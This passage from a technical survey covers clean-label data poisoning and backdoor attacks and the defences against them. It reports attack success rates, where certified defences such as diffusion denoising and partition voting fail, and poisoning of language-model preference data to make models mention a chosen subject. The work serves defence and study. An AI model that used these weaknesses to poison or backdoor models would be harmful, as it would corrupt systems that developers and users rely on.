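The main difficulty is finding the two poisons the method needs to start. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, an expert who never makes a mistake has to inspect about 200 random images on average, and one who misses 86% of the poisons has to inspect about 1,400. If only five images are poisoned, even an expert who never makes a mistake has to inspect nearly 17,000. The method is most practical against attacks with many poisons and can't work against an attack with only one.

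The defence also relies on the poisons being similar to one another. *SAGE* suggests that an attacker could vary them more, though this would make them somewhat less effective. The paper does not test this or any other attack adapted to the defence.

### Changing the training instead of the data set

Some defences are meant to make the poisons ineffective without removing any examples. The simplest is data augmentation. A faint pattern that depends on exact pixel positions may stop working when the victim shifts or crops the image. However, Geiping and colleagues found with gradient matching that an attacker who uses the same augmentation to craft the poisons can regain most of the lost success. Stronger augmentation, such as blending pairs of images, would make crafting harder, but an attacker who knows about it can simulate it too.

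*Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) compared several other defences on CIFAR-10. The attacker could alter 500 of the 50,000 images, changing each pixel value by at most 16, and made 100 attempts with each attack. The model targeted by the bullseye attack started from a pretrained network, while the one targeted by gradient matching was trained from scratch.

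| Defence | Bullseye success | Accuracy | Gradient-matching success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.5% | 65% | 92.3% |
| Deep k-NN | 25% | 93.7% | 3% | 86.3% |
| Adversarial training | 96% | 90.3% | 2% | 66.5% |
| Gradient clipping with noise | 7% | 93.9% | 4% | 76.0% |
| Friendly noise | 10% | 90.2% | 8% | 87.6% |
| Diffusion denoising | 0% | 93.3% | 9% | 86.5% |

Deep k-NN deleted only 31 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons, yet the attack almost always failed and accuracy fell by six points. Its results in the *SAGE* tests showed the same odd pattern.

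Adversarial training is a standard defence against evasion attacks. Each training step alters the images slightly to make the network misclassify them, then trains the network to label the altered images correctly. This makes the features less sensitive to faint patterns. In tests by Peri and colleagues, adversarial training stopped 98.6% of polytope attacks but reduced accuracy from about 94% to 85%. Hong and colleagues found that it hardly affected the bullseye attack, but their attacker had more poisons and knew the victim's network. The attacker in the tests by Peri and colleagues had five poisons and had to craft them using substitute networks.

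Geiping and others proposed a version of adversarial training for poisoning in 2021. At each step, the defender crafts poisons as an attacker would and trains the network to give correct answers despite them. Hong and colleagues object that a network trained this way may resist only the type of attack the defender simulated. They tested ordinary adversarial training instead, so their results don't measure how well training on simulated poisons works.

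Gradient clipping with noise limits the effect of each example on the weights. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$ in a batch of $B$ examples, the network moves along

$$\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert g_i \rVert}\right) + \text{noise}\right).$$

Differentially private training caps the size of each training example's gradient at $C$ and adds random noise to hide part of what remains. It was designed to keep a model from revealing any one person's data. It also offers a weak guarantee against poisoning, though many poisons can still push the model in the same direction. Accuracy did not fall when the victim started from a pretrained network, but it fell by 16 points when the victim trained from scratch.

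*HINT* (2023) explains that friendly noise is based on the observation that each effective poison raises the training loss in a small region around it. For every training image, the defender computes a noise pattern that reduces the network's accuracy as little as possible. During training, the defender adds this pattern and some weak random noise to the image, which disturbs the precise changes that a poison depends on. In networks trained from scratch, this defence lowered accuracy by about five points, compared with 16 for clipping.

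Hong and colleagues tested all these defences against the same poisons and did not adapt the attacks to any of them. They mention an adaptive attack on friendly noise as future work.

### Diffusion denoising

Hong and colleagues propose removing the attacker's changes from the images before training. The defender adds random noise to every training image, removes the noise with an existing diffusion model (an image generator trained to turn noisy images into clean ones), and trains on the result. The noise masks the faint pattern that the attacker added, and the diffusion model isn't trained to restore it. The defender doesn't need to know the target or the attack, and only has to process the data once.

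Hong and colleagues tested seven clean-label attacks, four on single targets and three backdoors. They report in summary that success rates fell to 0–16% with a negligible loss of accuracy. The results for transfer learning on CIFAR-10 support this. With a noise level of $\sigma = 0.1$, the success rate of feature collision fell from 69% to zero and that of the bullseye attack from 100% to zero, while accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. However, two of the backdoors had succeeded at most 7% of the time without a defence, so they were a weak test.

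The summary does not hold for networks trained from scratch. The next table gives the results for gradient matching when the attacker knew the victim's network. Hong and colleagues used two kinds of limit on the poisons. One caps the change to each pixel value at 16. The other caps an image's total distance from the original, so the attacker can change some pixels much more than others.

| Noise level $\sigma$ | Success, limit per pixel | Success, limit on distance | Accuracy |
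|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 71% | 92% |
| 0.1 | 9% | 54% | 86% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 10% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 11% | 46–47% |

At the lowest noise level, the attacker with the limit on distance still succeeded more than half the time. Defeating that attack took enough noise to lower accuracy by 20 points. More noise did not reduce the success rate further, probably because an inaccurate network often gives the adversarial label by chance. If a network is right 46% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over the nine other classes, it gives each wrong label 6% of the time.

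The lowest noise level also failed to stop the third backdoor. With the limit on distance, the backdoor's success rate rose from 41% to 67%. On Tiny ImageNet, with 250 poisons among 100,000 images, the same amount of noise reduced the convex polytope attack's success rate from 95% to 15% but left the bullseye attack's at 100%. Hong and colleagues report that more noise reduced the bullseye attack's success rate to 10–15%.

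Starting from a network pretrained on a large collection of other photographs recovers some of the lost accuracy. At $\sigma = 0.25$, accuracy rose from 72% to 79%, and gradient matching never succeeded. But with pretraining, gradient matching succeeded only 14% of the time even without denoising.

### What the denoising certificate covers

Denoising can also provide a certificate if the defender trains many networks instead of one. For each network, the defender adds fresh noise to a copy of the training set, and the diffusion model then removes it. The networks vote on the target. If nearly all of them agree despite the large random changes to their data, a much smaller change cannot overturn the vote, even if an attacker chose it.

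Let $p$ be a lower limit on the share of all such networks that give the winning label. The defender estimates it from the networks actually trained, with a small chance of error. The certified radius is then

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed value falls with probability $p$. For $\sigma = 0.25$ and $p = 0.99$, the radius is about 0.58. Hong and colleagues trained 10,000 small networks to compute such certificates, which took 1.7 days on one graphics processor. Depending on the noise level, the accuracy of the networks was between 58% and 92%.

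The radius limits the total pixel distance that the poisons have moved from their original images, not the number of poisons. With a pixel limit of 16, a single CIFAR-10 image can move by 3.48, six times the radius in the example. The 500 poisons in the tests could move by up to 1,740 in total. Even with $\sigma = 1$ and all 10,000 networks in agreement, the radius would be about 3.2 at 99.9% confidence, which is less than one poison can move.

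The certificate compares training on the altered images with training on the same images unaltered, so it does not cover false labels or unaltered genuine images that an attacker adds. It also applies to the vote of many networks, whereas the attack tests used one network at a time.

Hong and colleagues note that the attacks often fail even where the certificate guarantees nothing, and conclude that either the certificate is much too cautious or the attacks are weaker than they could be. One way to find out would be to run the diffusion model while crafting the poisons, as Geiping and colleagues did with augmentation, but all seven attacks tested were designed for victims who do not denoise their data.

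## Certificates that guarantee a minimum number of poisons

The denoising certificate limits how far the poisons can move, but not how many there are. To guarantee a minimum number of poisons, a defender has to limit the effect any one training example can have on the answer, whatever that example contains. The most common way is to train many models and use each example in only one or a few of them.

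### One example, one vote

The method of Levine and Feizi, Deep Partition Aggregation, has three steps:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule for turning an example into a number, assigns every training example to one of $k$ parts. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values and takes the remainder after division by $k$.
2. The defender trains a separate model on each part.
3. All $k$ models label the target, and the most common label is the answer. If two labels tie, the one that comes first in a fixed order wins.

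The hash must depend only on the example itself. If the defender assigned examples to parts in turn, inserting one example at the front would shift all the others into different parts and could change every model. Training must also be repeatable, because otherwise a model whose part the attacker never touched could change its vote by chance. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed.

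The guarantee follows from counting votes. Inserting or removing one example changes one part, so it changes at most one model. At worst, that model switches from the winning label to the runner-up, which reduces the winner's lead by two. If the winner has $n_a$ votes and the runner-up $n_b$, the lead after $r$ changes is at least $n_a - n_b - 2r$. The certified radius is therefore

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_a - n_b - t}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

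where $t$ is 0 if a tie goes to the winner and 1 if it goes to the runner-up.

Suppose that 250 models vote on a target, with 120 votes for the winner, 70 for the runner-up and 60 for other labels. If 25 votes switched from the winner to the runner-up, the two would tie at 95. The certified radius is therefore 25 if ties go to the winner and 24 if they go to the runner-up. Altering an example can move it from one model's training data to another's and so change two votes, which means the prediction is safe against only 12 alterations under either tie rule.

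The defender can compute the radius without knowing the correct label, even if the training set already contains poisons. If the attacker made at most $r$ changes, the clean training set is within $r$ changes of the poisoned one, so training on the clean set would have given the same prediction. That prediction may still be wrong, but the poisons didn't cause the error.

### Certified numbers on image datasets

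Levine and Feizi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), 43 kinds of German traffic signs, and CIFAR-10. The table's last column gives the largest number of insertions or removals against which at least half of the test images had a correct and certified answer.

| Dataset | Models | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Certified for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
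| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | None |

With $k$ models, the radius can never exceed $k/2$. Adding models raises this limit but leaves each model with less training data. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 models to 250 raises the limit from 25 to 125 but cuts each model's share from 1,000 images to 200. The models' predictions then differ so much that the certified number of poisons falls from nine to five. Digits are much easier to learn. With 3,000 models, each one is trained on only about 20 digits and is right half the time, but the errors are spread over many labels, so the vote is still right 93% of the time.

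On CIFAR-10, the vote had an accuracy of 70%, compared with 92–95% for the undefended networks in the previous section's defence tests. In exchange, the vote rules out attacks with up to nine poisons on half of the inputs. An attacker would prefer targets in the other half, and can choose an input on which the models disagree. However, the developer can see which predictions have a small radius and have someone check them.

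Much larger certificates are possible if the attacker can only change labels. In a second version of the method, every model first learns features from all the training images without their labels, then learns the labels from its own part. False labels cannot affect the features, and the models need far fewer labelled examples. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 models with 50 labels each were 89% accurate as a group, and half of the test images were certified against 392 false labels. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that, for half of the CIFAR-10 test images, 35 false labels would be enough to change an ordinary network's prediction. When the task was to tell handwritten ones from sevens, Levine and Feizi certified every correct answer against 5,952 false labels among 13,007.

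This version's guarantee does not cover outsiders who post altered images with correct labels, because its proof assumes that the attacker leaves the images unchanged.

### Other ways to divide the data and count the votes

Bagging is an older way of training many models. Each one gets its own random sample of the training set, and the samples may overlap. Suppose that an attacker alters ten of 50,000 examples and each model trains on 1,000 random draws. The chance that a model sees none of the ten is

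$$\left(1 - \frac{10}{50{,}000}\right)^{1000} \approx 82\%.$$

The attacker can therefore influence at most about 18% of the votes, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than 36 percentage points. With 50 separate parts, ten insertions can influence ten models, or 20%, so the two methods give similar protection. Ten alterations can influence 20 of the 50 separate models, so bagging has an advantage in that case.

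In practice, bagging has given weaker certificates than training models on separate parts of the data. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compare published results for CIFAR-10. With separate parts, more than 46% of test images had correct, certified answers against 10 poisons, and about 34% did against 20. For bagging and similar methods, the figures were below 40% and 25%. Bagging certificates also have a small chance of being false, because the defender can train only a limited number of models and has to estimate how models trained on all possible samples would vote. That chance was 0.1% for a test set of fixed size, and it grows as the system makes more predictions.

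Wang and colleagues propose Finite Aggregation, which reuses examples according to a fixed plan. The defender splits the data into $kd$ small parts and trains $kd$ models, each on $d$ parts. With $k = 50$ and $d = 16$, the defender trains 800 models, each on 16 of the 800 parts. Each model still trains on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a poison still reaches one model in 50.

The gain comes from limiting the attacker's choice of models. With separate parts, the attacker can put each poison in a part whose model votes for the winner, so every poison reduces the lead by two votes. With Finite Aggregation, each poison reaches 16 models at once, and some of these probably vote for the runner-up already. Suppose 60% of the models vote for the winner, 30% for the runner-up and 10% for other labels. With 50 separate models, the lead is 15 votes and the radius is seven. If every group of 16 had the same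 mix of votes, a poison could reduce the lead by an average of only 1.3 votes per model it reaches, and the radius would be 11.

The actual gains are smaller because real groups differ, and the certificate has to allow for an attacker who picks the most favourable ones. At the same clean accuracy, Finite Aggregation raised the share of certified test images by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs, but the defender has to train $d$ times as many models.

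Run-off election, which Rezaei and others introduced in 2023, keeps the training the same but adds a second round of voting, in which all the models choose between the two leading labels. In the example with 250 models, 60 voted for neither of these labels. If 45 of those 60 vote for the first-round winner and the rest for the runner-up, the second round ends 165 to 85. The lead grows from 50 to 80, so the certified radius can rise from 25 to as much as 40. It may be lower because the attacker can also try to get a different label into the second round.

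Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, compared plain voting with a run-off for the first token of a language model's reply. They split preference data, which is used to teach models which answers people favour, among 20 models. Plain voting can certify a token against nine changes to the data only if all 20 models agree, which happened for 46%, 10% and 23% of prompts with three different base models. The run-off certified 62%, 42% and 54%.

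### Why a better defence needs a better learner

More models help only if they stay accurate with less data, so the certified radius depends on how much data it takes to learn the answer. The Lethal Dose Conjecture is that if the best training method needs $n$ clean examples to learn the answer, no defence trained on $N$ examples can tolerate more than order $N/n$ poisons. Wang and colleagues use this to argue that partition voting is optimal up to a constant factor.

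Suppose that the best method, given $n$ clean examples, predicts the target's correct label with probability $p_a$ and the most common wrong label with probability $p_b$. The defender divides the training set into $N/n$ parts, so that each model gets $n$ examples. If the hash spreads the data evenly, about a share $p_a$ of the models vote for the correct label and a share $p_b$ for the wrong one. The certified radius is then about

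$$\frac{p_a - p_b}{2} \cdot \frac{N}{n}.$$

With 50,000 examples, $n = 1{,}000$ and probabilities of 70% and 20%, the radius is about 12. According to the conjecture, no defence can tolerate more than on the order of 50 poisons. The radius and the conjectured limit both grow in proportion to $N/n$, so better defences can only improve the constant factor. Nobody knows how large that factor can be, and a defence that tolerated ten times as many poisons would not contradict the argument.

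The argument is weaker when labels are noisy, and parts just large enough to learn from are not always the best choice. For the coin that lands heads 51% of the time, a million tosses can be split into 244 parts, each just large enough to learn the likelier side with 90% confidence. The vote among these parts has a certified radius of about 97 relabelled tosses. If every part holds a single toss, the vote is the majority of all the tosses and withstands nearly 10,000 relabellings, because although each "model" is right only 51% of the time, there are a million of them.

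By this argument, a training method that needs less data should lead to larger certificates. Wang and colleagues tested this with AutoAugment, a set of ready-made recipes for distorting training images. Models trained with it were as accurate as the original ones with half as much data on CIFAR-10 and a quarter to a third as much on traffic signs. They therefore increased the number of models until each was about as accurate as before. For similar certified accuracy, the vote then tolerated about twice as many poisons on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs.

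The new models also trained for longer (600 passes through the data on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on traffic signs, compared with 200 for the original models), with smaller batches and a lower learning rate. Augmentation may therefore not explain the whole gain, but any change that makes better use of limited data supports the argument equally well.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers seemed to be a counterexample. On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour defence of Jia and colleagues tolerated far more poisons than partition voting, as long as low accuracy was acceptable. It compared images by a standard description of their edges, and Wang and colleagues inferred from this that it had a better learner. To test this, they built a partition vote from models that used the same description. Each model looked up the training images within a fixed distance of the image being classified and abstained if there were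 none. This vote was about as robust as the nearest-neighbour defence.

### The cost of many models

Training many models doesn't have to take longer than training one, since each sees only part of the data. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also made the models smaller. The computation in most networks grows with the square of the width of their layers, so dividing the width by $\sqrt{k}$ keeps the total cost of $k$ models roughly constant. They tested this on ImageNet, with the photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels:

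| Models | Total training time | Time to label 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 4 | 3.3 hours | 32 seconds |
| 9 | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds |
| 16 | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

Prediction took longer because some of the computation, such as the final layer for 1,000 classes, shrinks more slowly than the rest. Larger batches reduced the time for 16 models to 78 seconds.

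Sixteen models can certify a prediction against at most eight insertions. The gradient-matching attack on ImageNet altered about 640 images, and certifying against that many alterations would take more than 2,500 models. Each model would have only about 500 images to learn 1,000 classes from.

### Certificates for language models

A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so changing an early token can change the rest of the answer. To certify a whole answer, Ghitu and Wicker have the models vote on every token. The winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there. The certificate for the answer is the smallest radius of any of its tokens, so one close vote weakens the certificate for the whole answer. In the tests with 20 models and a run-off, the certified stretch at the start of a reply averaged about eight tokens against one change to the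 training data and about one token against nine changes.

Much of this strictness is unnecessary. Nobody is harmed if poisons change the opening of cleaning advice from "You should" to "To clean", but advice to mix bleach with ammonia is dangerous. Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish *stability*, meaning that no token changes, from *validity*, meaning that the answer doesn't become one of a set of harmful ones.

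Validity is easier to guarantee because a harmful token that few models vote for has to overtake every other token. Suppose 12 of 20 models start their reply with "Sorry", eight with "I" and none with "Sure". Changing three votes is enough to make "I" win, but both "Sorry" and "I" could lead to a refusal. To make "Sure" win outright, the attacker has to change eight votes, six from "Sorry" and two from "I". Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm calculates this number in general. It moves votes to the harmful token, first from the leading token until that token is level with the second, then from both until they are level with the third, and so on until the harmful token wins.

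Their largest test used models that call software tools. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts of 100 and fine-tuned a model with about one billion weights on each part. In the median test case, the certified radius was 249, almost the maximum for 500 models. The radius counts both insertions and removals, so an attacker who only inserts examples would have to add about 0.5% of the size of the data. The vote was correct in 67% of cases, compared with 40% for the same model without fine-tuning. All 500 models can be trained in less than two hours on one graphics processor. However, an answer then takes 150 seconds on that processor instead of 0.3, because the models run one after another. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but require much more hardware.

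Fine-tuning only the last three layers lets the models share the computation in the earlier ones. This made answers about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

A radius of 249 means that the 500 models agreed almost completely in a typical case. They probably agree because they all start from the same pretrained model and learn only a little from their 100 examples. A poison in the pretraining data could change all 500 votes at once, so the certificate doesn't cover attacks like the pretraining backdoor of Souly and colleagues. The models can also agree on a wrong answer, and their vote chose the wrong tool a third of the time.

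Ghitu and Wicker also certify groups of prompts. With the 20 models trained on preference data, they could guarantee for 26–55% of individual prompts that nine changes would not produce a specified harmful first token. For batches of 100 prompts, the figure was 93–99%. The batch figure is higher because the attacker has to change the responses to many prompts with the same nine poisons, and poisons that work on one prompt may not work on another. The batch certificate guarantees that most of the batch is safe but doesn't protect any particular prompt, so it is of little use against an attacker who cares about only one.

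### Guarantees from differential privacy

A defender can also limit the effect of each example by training every model with added randomness. Differential privacy measures how well this works. A randomized training method satisfies differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$ if inserting or removing one example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most $e^\varepsilon$.

Let the outcome be the label that the trained model gives to the target. If an attacker makes $k$ changes, each can multiply or divide a label's probability by at most $e^\varepsilon$, so all of them together can change it by a factor of at most $e^{k\varepsilon}$. If the two most likely labels have probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$ without poisons, the first remains more likely as long as

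$$e^{-k\varepsilon} p_a > e^{k\varepsilon} p_b, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad k < \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\ln\frac{p_a}{p_b}.$$

With $p_a = 0.9$, $p_b = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 10.99, so the certificate covers ten changes. Because probabilities add up to one, the wrong label can win only if its probability rises from 0.1 to at least 0.5, a factor of five. Sixteen changes can raise it by a factor of at most $e^{1.6} \approx 4.95$, so the certificate can be improved to cover 16.

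Both numbers depend on $\varepsilon$ being very small. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the same probabilities certify only one change. The certificate applies to the most likely label over many training runs, so the defender has to train many models to identify it. A developer who trains one model gets a weaker guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and ten changes, that model still gives the correct label with probability at least 73%.

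Neural networks rarely meet the strict definition. Clipping gradients and adding noise, the usual method, satisfies a looser one that allows a small additional probability $\delta$:

$$\Pr[\text{outcome without poisons}] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[\text{outcome with poisons}] + \delta.$$

The same training method satisfies this for many pairs of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, since a larger $\varepsilon$ allows a smaller $\delta$. Earlier certificates used one such pair or a similar summary, and lost some of the available protection. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the whole curve $\delta(\varepsilon)$. Rearranging the inequality shows that an outcome with probability $p$ still has a probability of at least $e^{-\varepsilon}(p - \delta(\varepsilon))$ after poisoning, for every $\varepsilon$. The paper applies this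 to two outcomes, "the winning label" and "anything except the runner-up", and chooses the best $\varepsilon$ for each. The prediction is safe if

$$\max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(p_a - \delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) + \max_{\varepsilon}\, e^{-\varepsilon}\bigl(1 - p_b - \delta(\varepsilon)\bigr) > 1,$$

because the winner must then still be more likely than the runner-up.

Partition voting is a special case. If we pick one of the 250 models at random and use its label, up to $R$ insertions or removals change the result with a probability of at most $R/250$, because they can affect at most $R$ models. This corresponds to $\varepsilon = 0$ and $\delta = R/250$. In the example, $p_a = 120/250$ and $p_b = 70/250$, so the condition holds for up to 24 changes, the same number as before when ties go to the runner-up.

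The paper improves the guarantee further by treating insertions and removals separately. To certify 100 changes, it checks 100 insertions, 99 insertions and one removal, and so on through all 101 combinations, instead of using a single bound that covers them all. It also reports a flaw in a 2023 analysis, which did not account for the combined effect of several poisons in the same batch. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the new method certified more than this earlier type of analysis, even with the flaw left uncorrected. The defender still has to train many models, and the noise reduces their accuracy.

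### Tracking every reachable set of weights

All these guarantees apply to a vote or to an average over random training runs, but developers usually deploy a single model. Another approach tries to certify that model directly. Sosnin and others (2025), cited in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026), adapted abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification, to training by gradient descent. For each weight, the program keeps a range that contains every value the weight could have under any permitted attack. At each training step, it widens the ranges to cover how far the poisons could move the weights, given the current ranges. If every combination of weights in the final ranges gives the target the same label, no permitted attack can change the prediction.

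The difficulty is that the ranges can grow much faster than the real uncertainty. Suppose a model has one weight $w$ and learns the average $\bar{x}$ of its data through the step

$$w \leftarrow w - 0.1\,(w - \bar{x}),$$

and the poisons can shift $\bar{x}$ by at most 0.1 either way. The weight can then never be more than 0.1 away from its unpoisoned value, because each step removes a tenth of any existing difference. But a program that computes the ranges of $w$ and $0.1(w - \bar{x})$ separately ignores the fact that both contain the same $w$. It has to allow for the highest value of $w$ in one place and the lowest in the other, so the range grows by a tenth at each step instead of shrinking. After ten steps, the computed limit is 0.16, compared with a true limit of 0.065. After 100 steps, it is about 1,400.

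Careful methods can track some of these connections. But large networks have millions of interacting weights and train for many thousands of steps, so useful ranges are much harder to get for them than for small models with short training runs.

### How many poisons it takes to capture one vote

Certificates based on voting assume that a single poison gives the attacker complete control over any model trained on it. This is close to true if the attacker can use false labels, because one mislabelled copy of the target is often enough to change a model's prediction. The attacker can also choose which model receives the copy, by changing a few pixel values until the hash assigns it to that model's part of the training data. Overturning the vote of 120 to 70 would therefore take about 26 mislabelled copies, barely more than the certified minimum.

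Clean-label attackers probably need more poisons. In the polytope experiments, even five poisons among 500 images succeeded only about half the time. If it took five clean-label poisons to change one model's prediction, overturning the same vote would take about 130. A certificate could use this higher number only if someone proved that fewer than five poisons can never change a model's prediction.

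Ghitu and Wicker tested a vote of 20 models against an attack far beyond its certified radius. The attacker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. Each model's part of the data contained many poisons, so the certificate guaranteed nothing. The attack succeeded in 49% of cases against one model trained on all the data and in 6% against the vote. The vote also reduced the success rate in every test with other subjects and base models. However, the attack was not designed to defeat a vote, and it aimed to change the models' general behaviour rather than one answer.

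A certificate can guarantee a higher minimum if the attacker may only make small changes to each poison. Rose and Oprea combine bagging with random noise to make use of this limit. Their attacker alters up to $m$ training images, each by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. If a model's random sample contains $s$ of these images, the whole sample moves by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{s}$, and the noise only has to mask that distance. With 500 poisons among 50,000 images, a sample of 1,000 contains about ten, so it moves by at most about $3.2\epsilon$. If each model trained on all the images, the distance would be up to about $22\epsilon$, and masking it would take about seven times as much noise.

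The improvement was large in one test on handwritten ones and sevens, in which the attacker could also alter the test image slightly. With 2% of the training images poisoned, the combined method certified correct answers for more than 45% of test images. Adding noise to the full training set certified none once 0.5% or more of the training images were poisoned.

The advantage over plain bagging disappears quickly as the permitted changes grow. On MNIST, the certificates were substantially larger when each image could change by a distance of 1, but hardly any larger when it could change by 2. Some of the CIFAR-10 tests used a limit of 0.5, whereas the attacks in the previous sections changed images by up to 1.74 even with the stricter pixel limit of 8. Against poisons like those, a defender must mostly assume that one poison is enough to control a model. Rose and Oprea trained 1,000 models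 for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for MNIST to obtain these certificates.

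## How attacks and defences are scored

Certified radii from different papers are comparable once they use the same counting convention. Researchers have measured success rates with different victim networks, training methods, pixel limits and choices of targets, all of which affect the result, so these rates are not comparable across papers.

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, measured how much these choices matter. They recreated the original tests of two clean-label attacks. Feature collision used 50 poisons among 50,000 images, against a small network that the victim fine-tuned. Convex polytope used five poisons among 500 images, against a victim who retrained only the last layer. They then changed one part of each test at a time and ran 100 attacks on random targets for each version.

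| Change to the original test | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 88% |
| Pretraining with augmentation (Adam) | 42% | 37% |
| Pretraining with augmentation (SGD) | 51% | 12% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim's network | 4% | 88% (already used) |
| Pixel limit of 8 | 7% | 80% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Architecture unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |
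| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

Feature collision's 92% success rate depended on the small network and the lack of a pixel limit. The original attack discouraged large pixel changes but did not cap them, and it left one poison image of a cat unrecognisable. The polytope attack still worked under a tighter limit, but it usually failed when the victim used data augmentation or an architecture unfamiliar to the attacker.

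Schwarzschild and colleagues also conclude that networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual algorithm for image classifiers, are harder to poison than those trained with Adam, the algorithm in the original tests. The table supports this only for the polytope attack. (Their main text gives 19% instead of 12% for that result, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

An attack's measured success rate can change even when researchers rebuild the same test. Shafahi and colleagues reported that feature collision succeeded 53% of the time with airplanes as targets and "frog" as the adversarial label, but it succeeded 80% of the time in the rebuilt test.

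Which attack looks stronger can depend on the size of the dataset, even if the poisoned share stays at 1%. When Schwarzschild and colleagues went from 5 poisons among 500 images to 500 among 50,000, feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while the polytope attack's fell from 100% to 26%.

### A common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a benchmark with fixed conditions so that attacks can be compared. Every attack gets the same randomly chosen targets and base images, and may change each pixel value by at most 8. The victim trains with SGD and standard augmentation. The CIFAR-10 transfer-learning test uses features from a network pretrained on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 other classes. The attacker poisons 25 of 2,500 images in that test, and 500 of 50,000 when the victim trains from scratch. Each CIFAR-10 test has 100 trials.

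Under these conditions, gradient matching succeeded in 26% of attacks on networks trained from scratch, averaged over three architectures. None of the five other attacks exceeded 3%. On Tiny ImageNet, bullseye polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, but each had only 25 trials, so the difference is three successes.

A comparison of attacks at a fixed poison budget is fair only for that budget. In the transfer-learning test with 25 poisons, the polytope attack had a success rate of 33%, compared with 22% for feature collision. With 250 poisons, feature collision did better, with a success rate of 93% compared with 49% for the polytope attack.

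The budget may also be larger than a real attacker could manage. The poisons all come from one class, so 25 poisons make up a tenth of its 250 images. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class and found that the most common source supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker who controlled a single website would usually supply less than a tenth of a class's images.

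Researchers must post their poisoned images online to appear on the benchmark's public leaderboard, so that others can check the result. This is useful because published numbers can contain mistakes. Schwarzschild and colleagues list a 32% success rate on the leaderboard for feature collision on Tiny ImageNet with an unknown architecture, but their paper gives 2%.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can hide large differences between targets. Xu and colleagues used gradient matching to attack 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes, trying each of the nine wrong labels as the adversarial label. They used 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, and trained eight networks for each of the 900 pairs of target and label. The average success rate was 78.94%. The attack succeeded against all eight networks for 58.67% of the pairs, but against at most three of the eight for 17.44%.

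They expected the difficult targets to be the ones that clean networks find easy to classify. To measure this, they train $M$ clean networks from different random weights and check each network's answer on the target after each of $N$ passes through the data. The share of correct answers is the *ergodic prediction accuracy*, or EPA:

$$\mathrm{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m,\,n} c_{m,n},$$

where $c_{m,n}$ is 1 if network $m$ gives the correct label after pass $n$, and 0 if it does not. On CIFAR-10, they used 100 networks and 40 passes, which gives 4,000 answers per image. An image that every network learns early and never forgets has an EPA close to 1. An image whose label keeps changing during training has a lower one, even if the finished networks all get it right.

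Xu and colleagues then attacked the 50 images with the highest EPA and the 50 with the lowest in each class. For airplanes, the success rate was 47% for the high-EPA images and 94% for the low-EPA images.

This comparison may exaggerate the difference, because clean networks often misclassify the low-EPA images anyway. Attacks on one car image with an EPA of 0.03 succeeded 99% of the time, but clean networks already misclassified it 97% of the time. For 1,135 of the 9,000 pairs of target and label, the clean model already gave the adversarial label. Xu and colleagues excluded these pairs from a later comparison of adversarial labels but do not mention excluding them here.

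Two other results avoid this problem. The transfer-learning tests used only targets that all 100 clean networks classified correctly at the end of training. Bullseye polytope still succeeded on 50% of the high-EPA targets and 95% of the low-EPA ones, while feature collision succeeded on 1% and 28%. In another test, the fully trained clean networks classified each lower-EPA target as an airplane with more than 98% confidence. Attacks meant to get these targets classified as birds succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 47% for airplanes with an EPA close to 1. A developer therefore can't tell which inputs are safe from the finished model's confidence alone.

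The difference between the groups also depends on the budget, as the results for dogs show:

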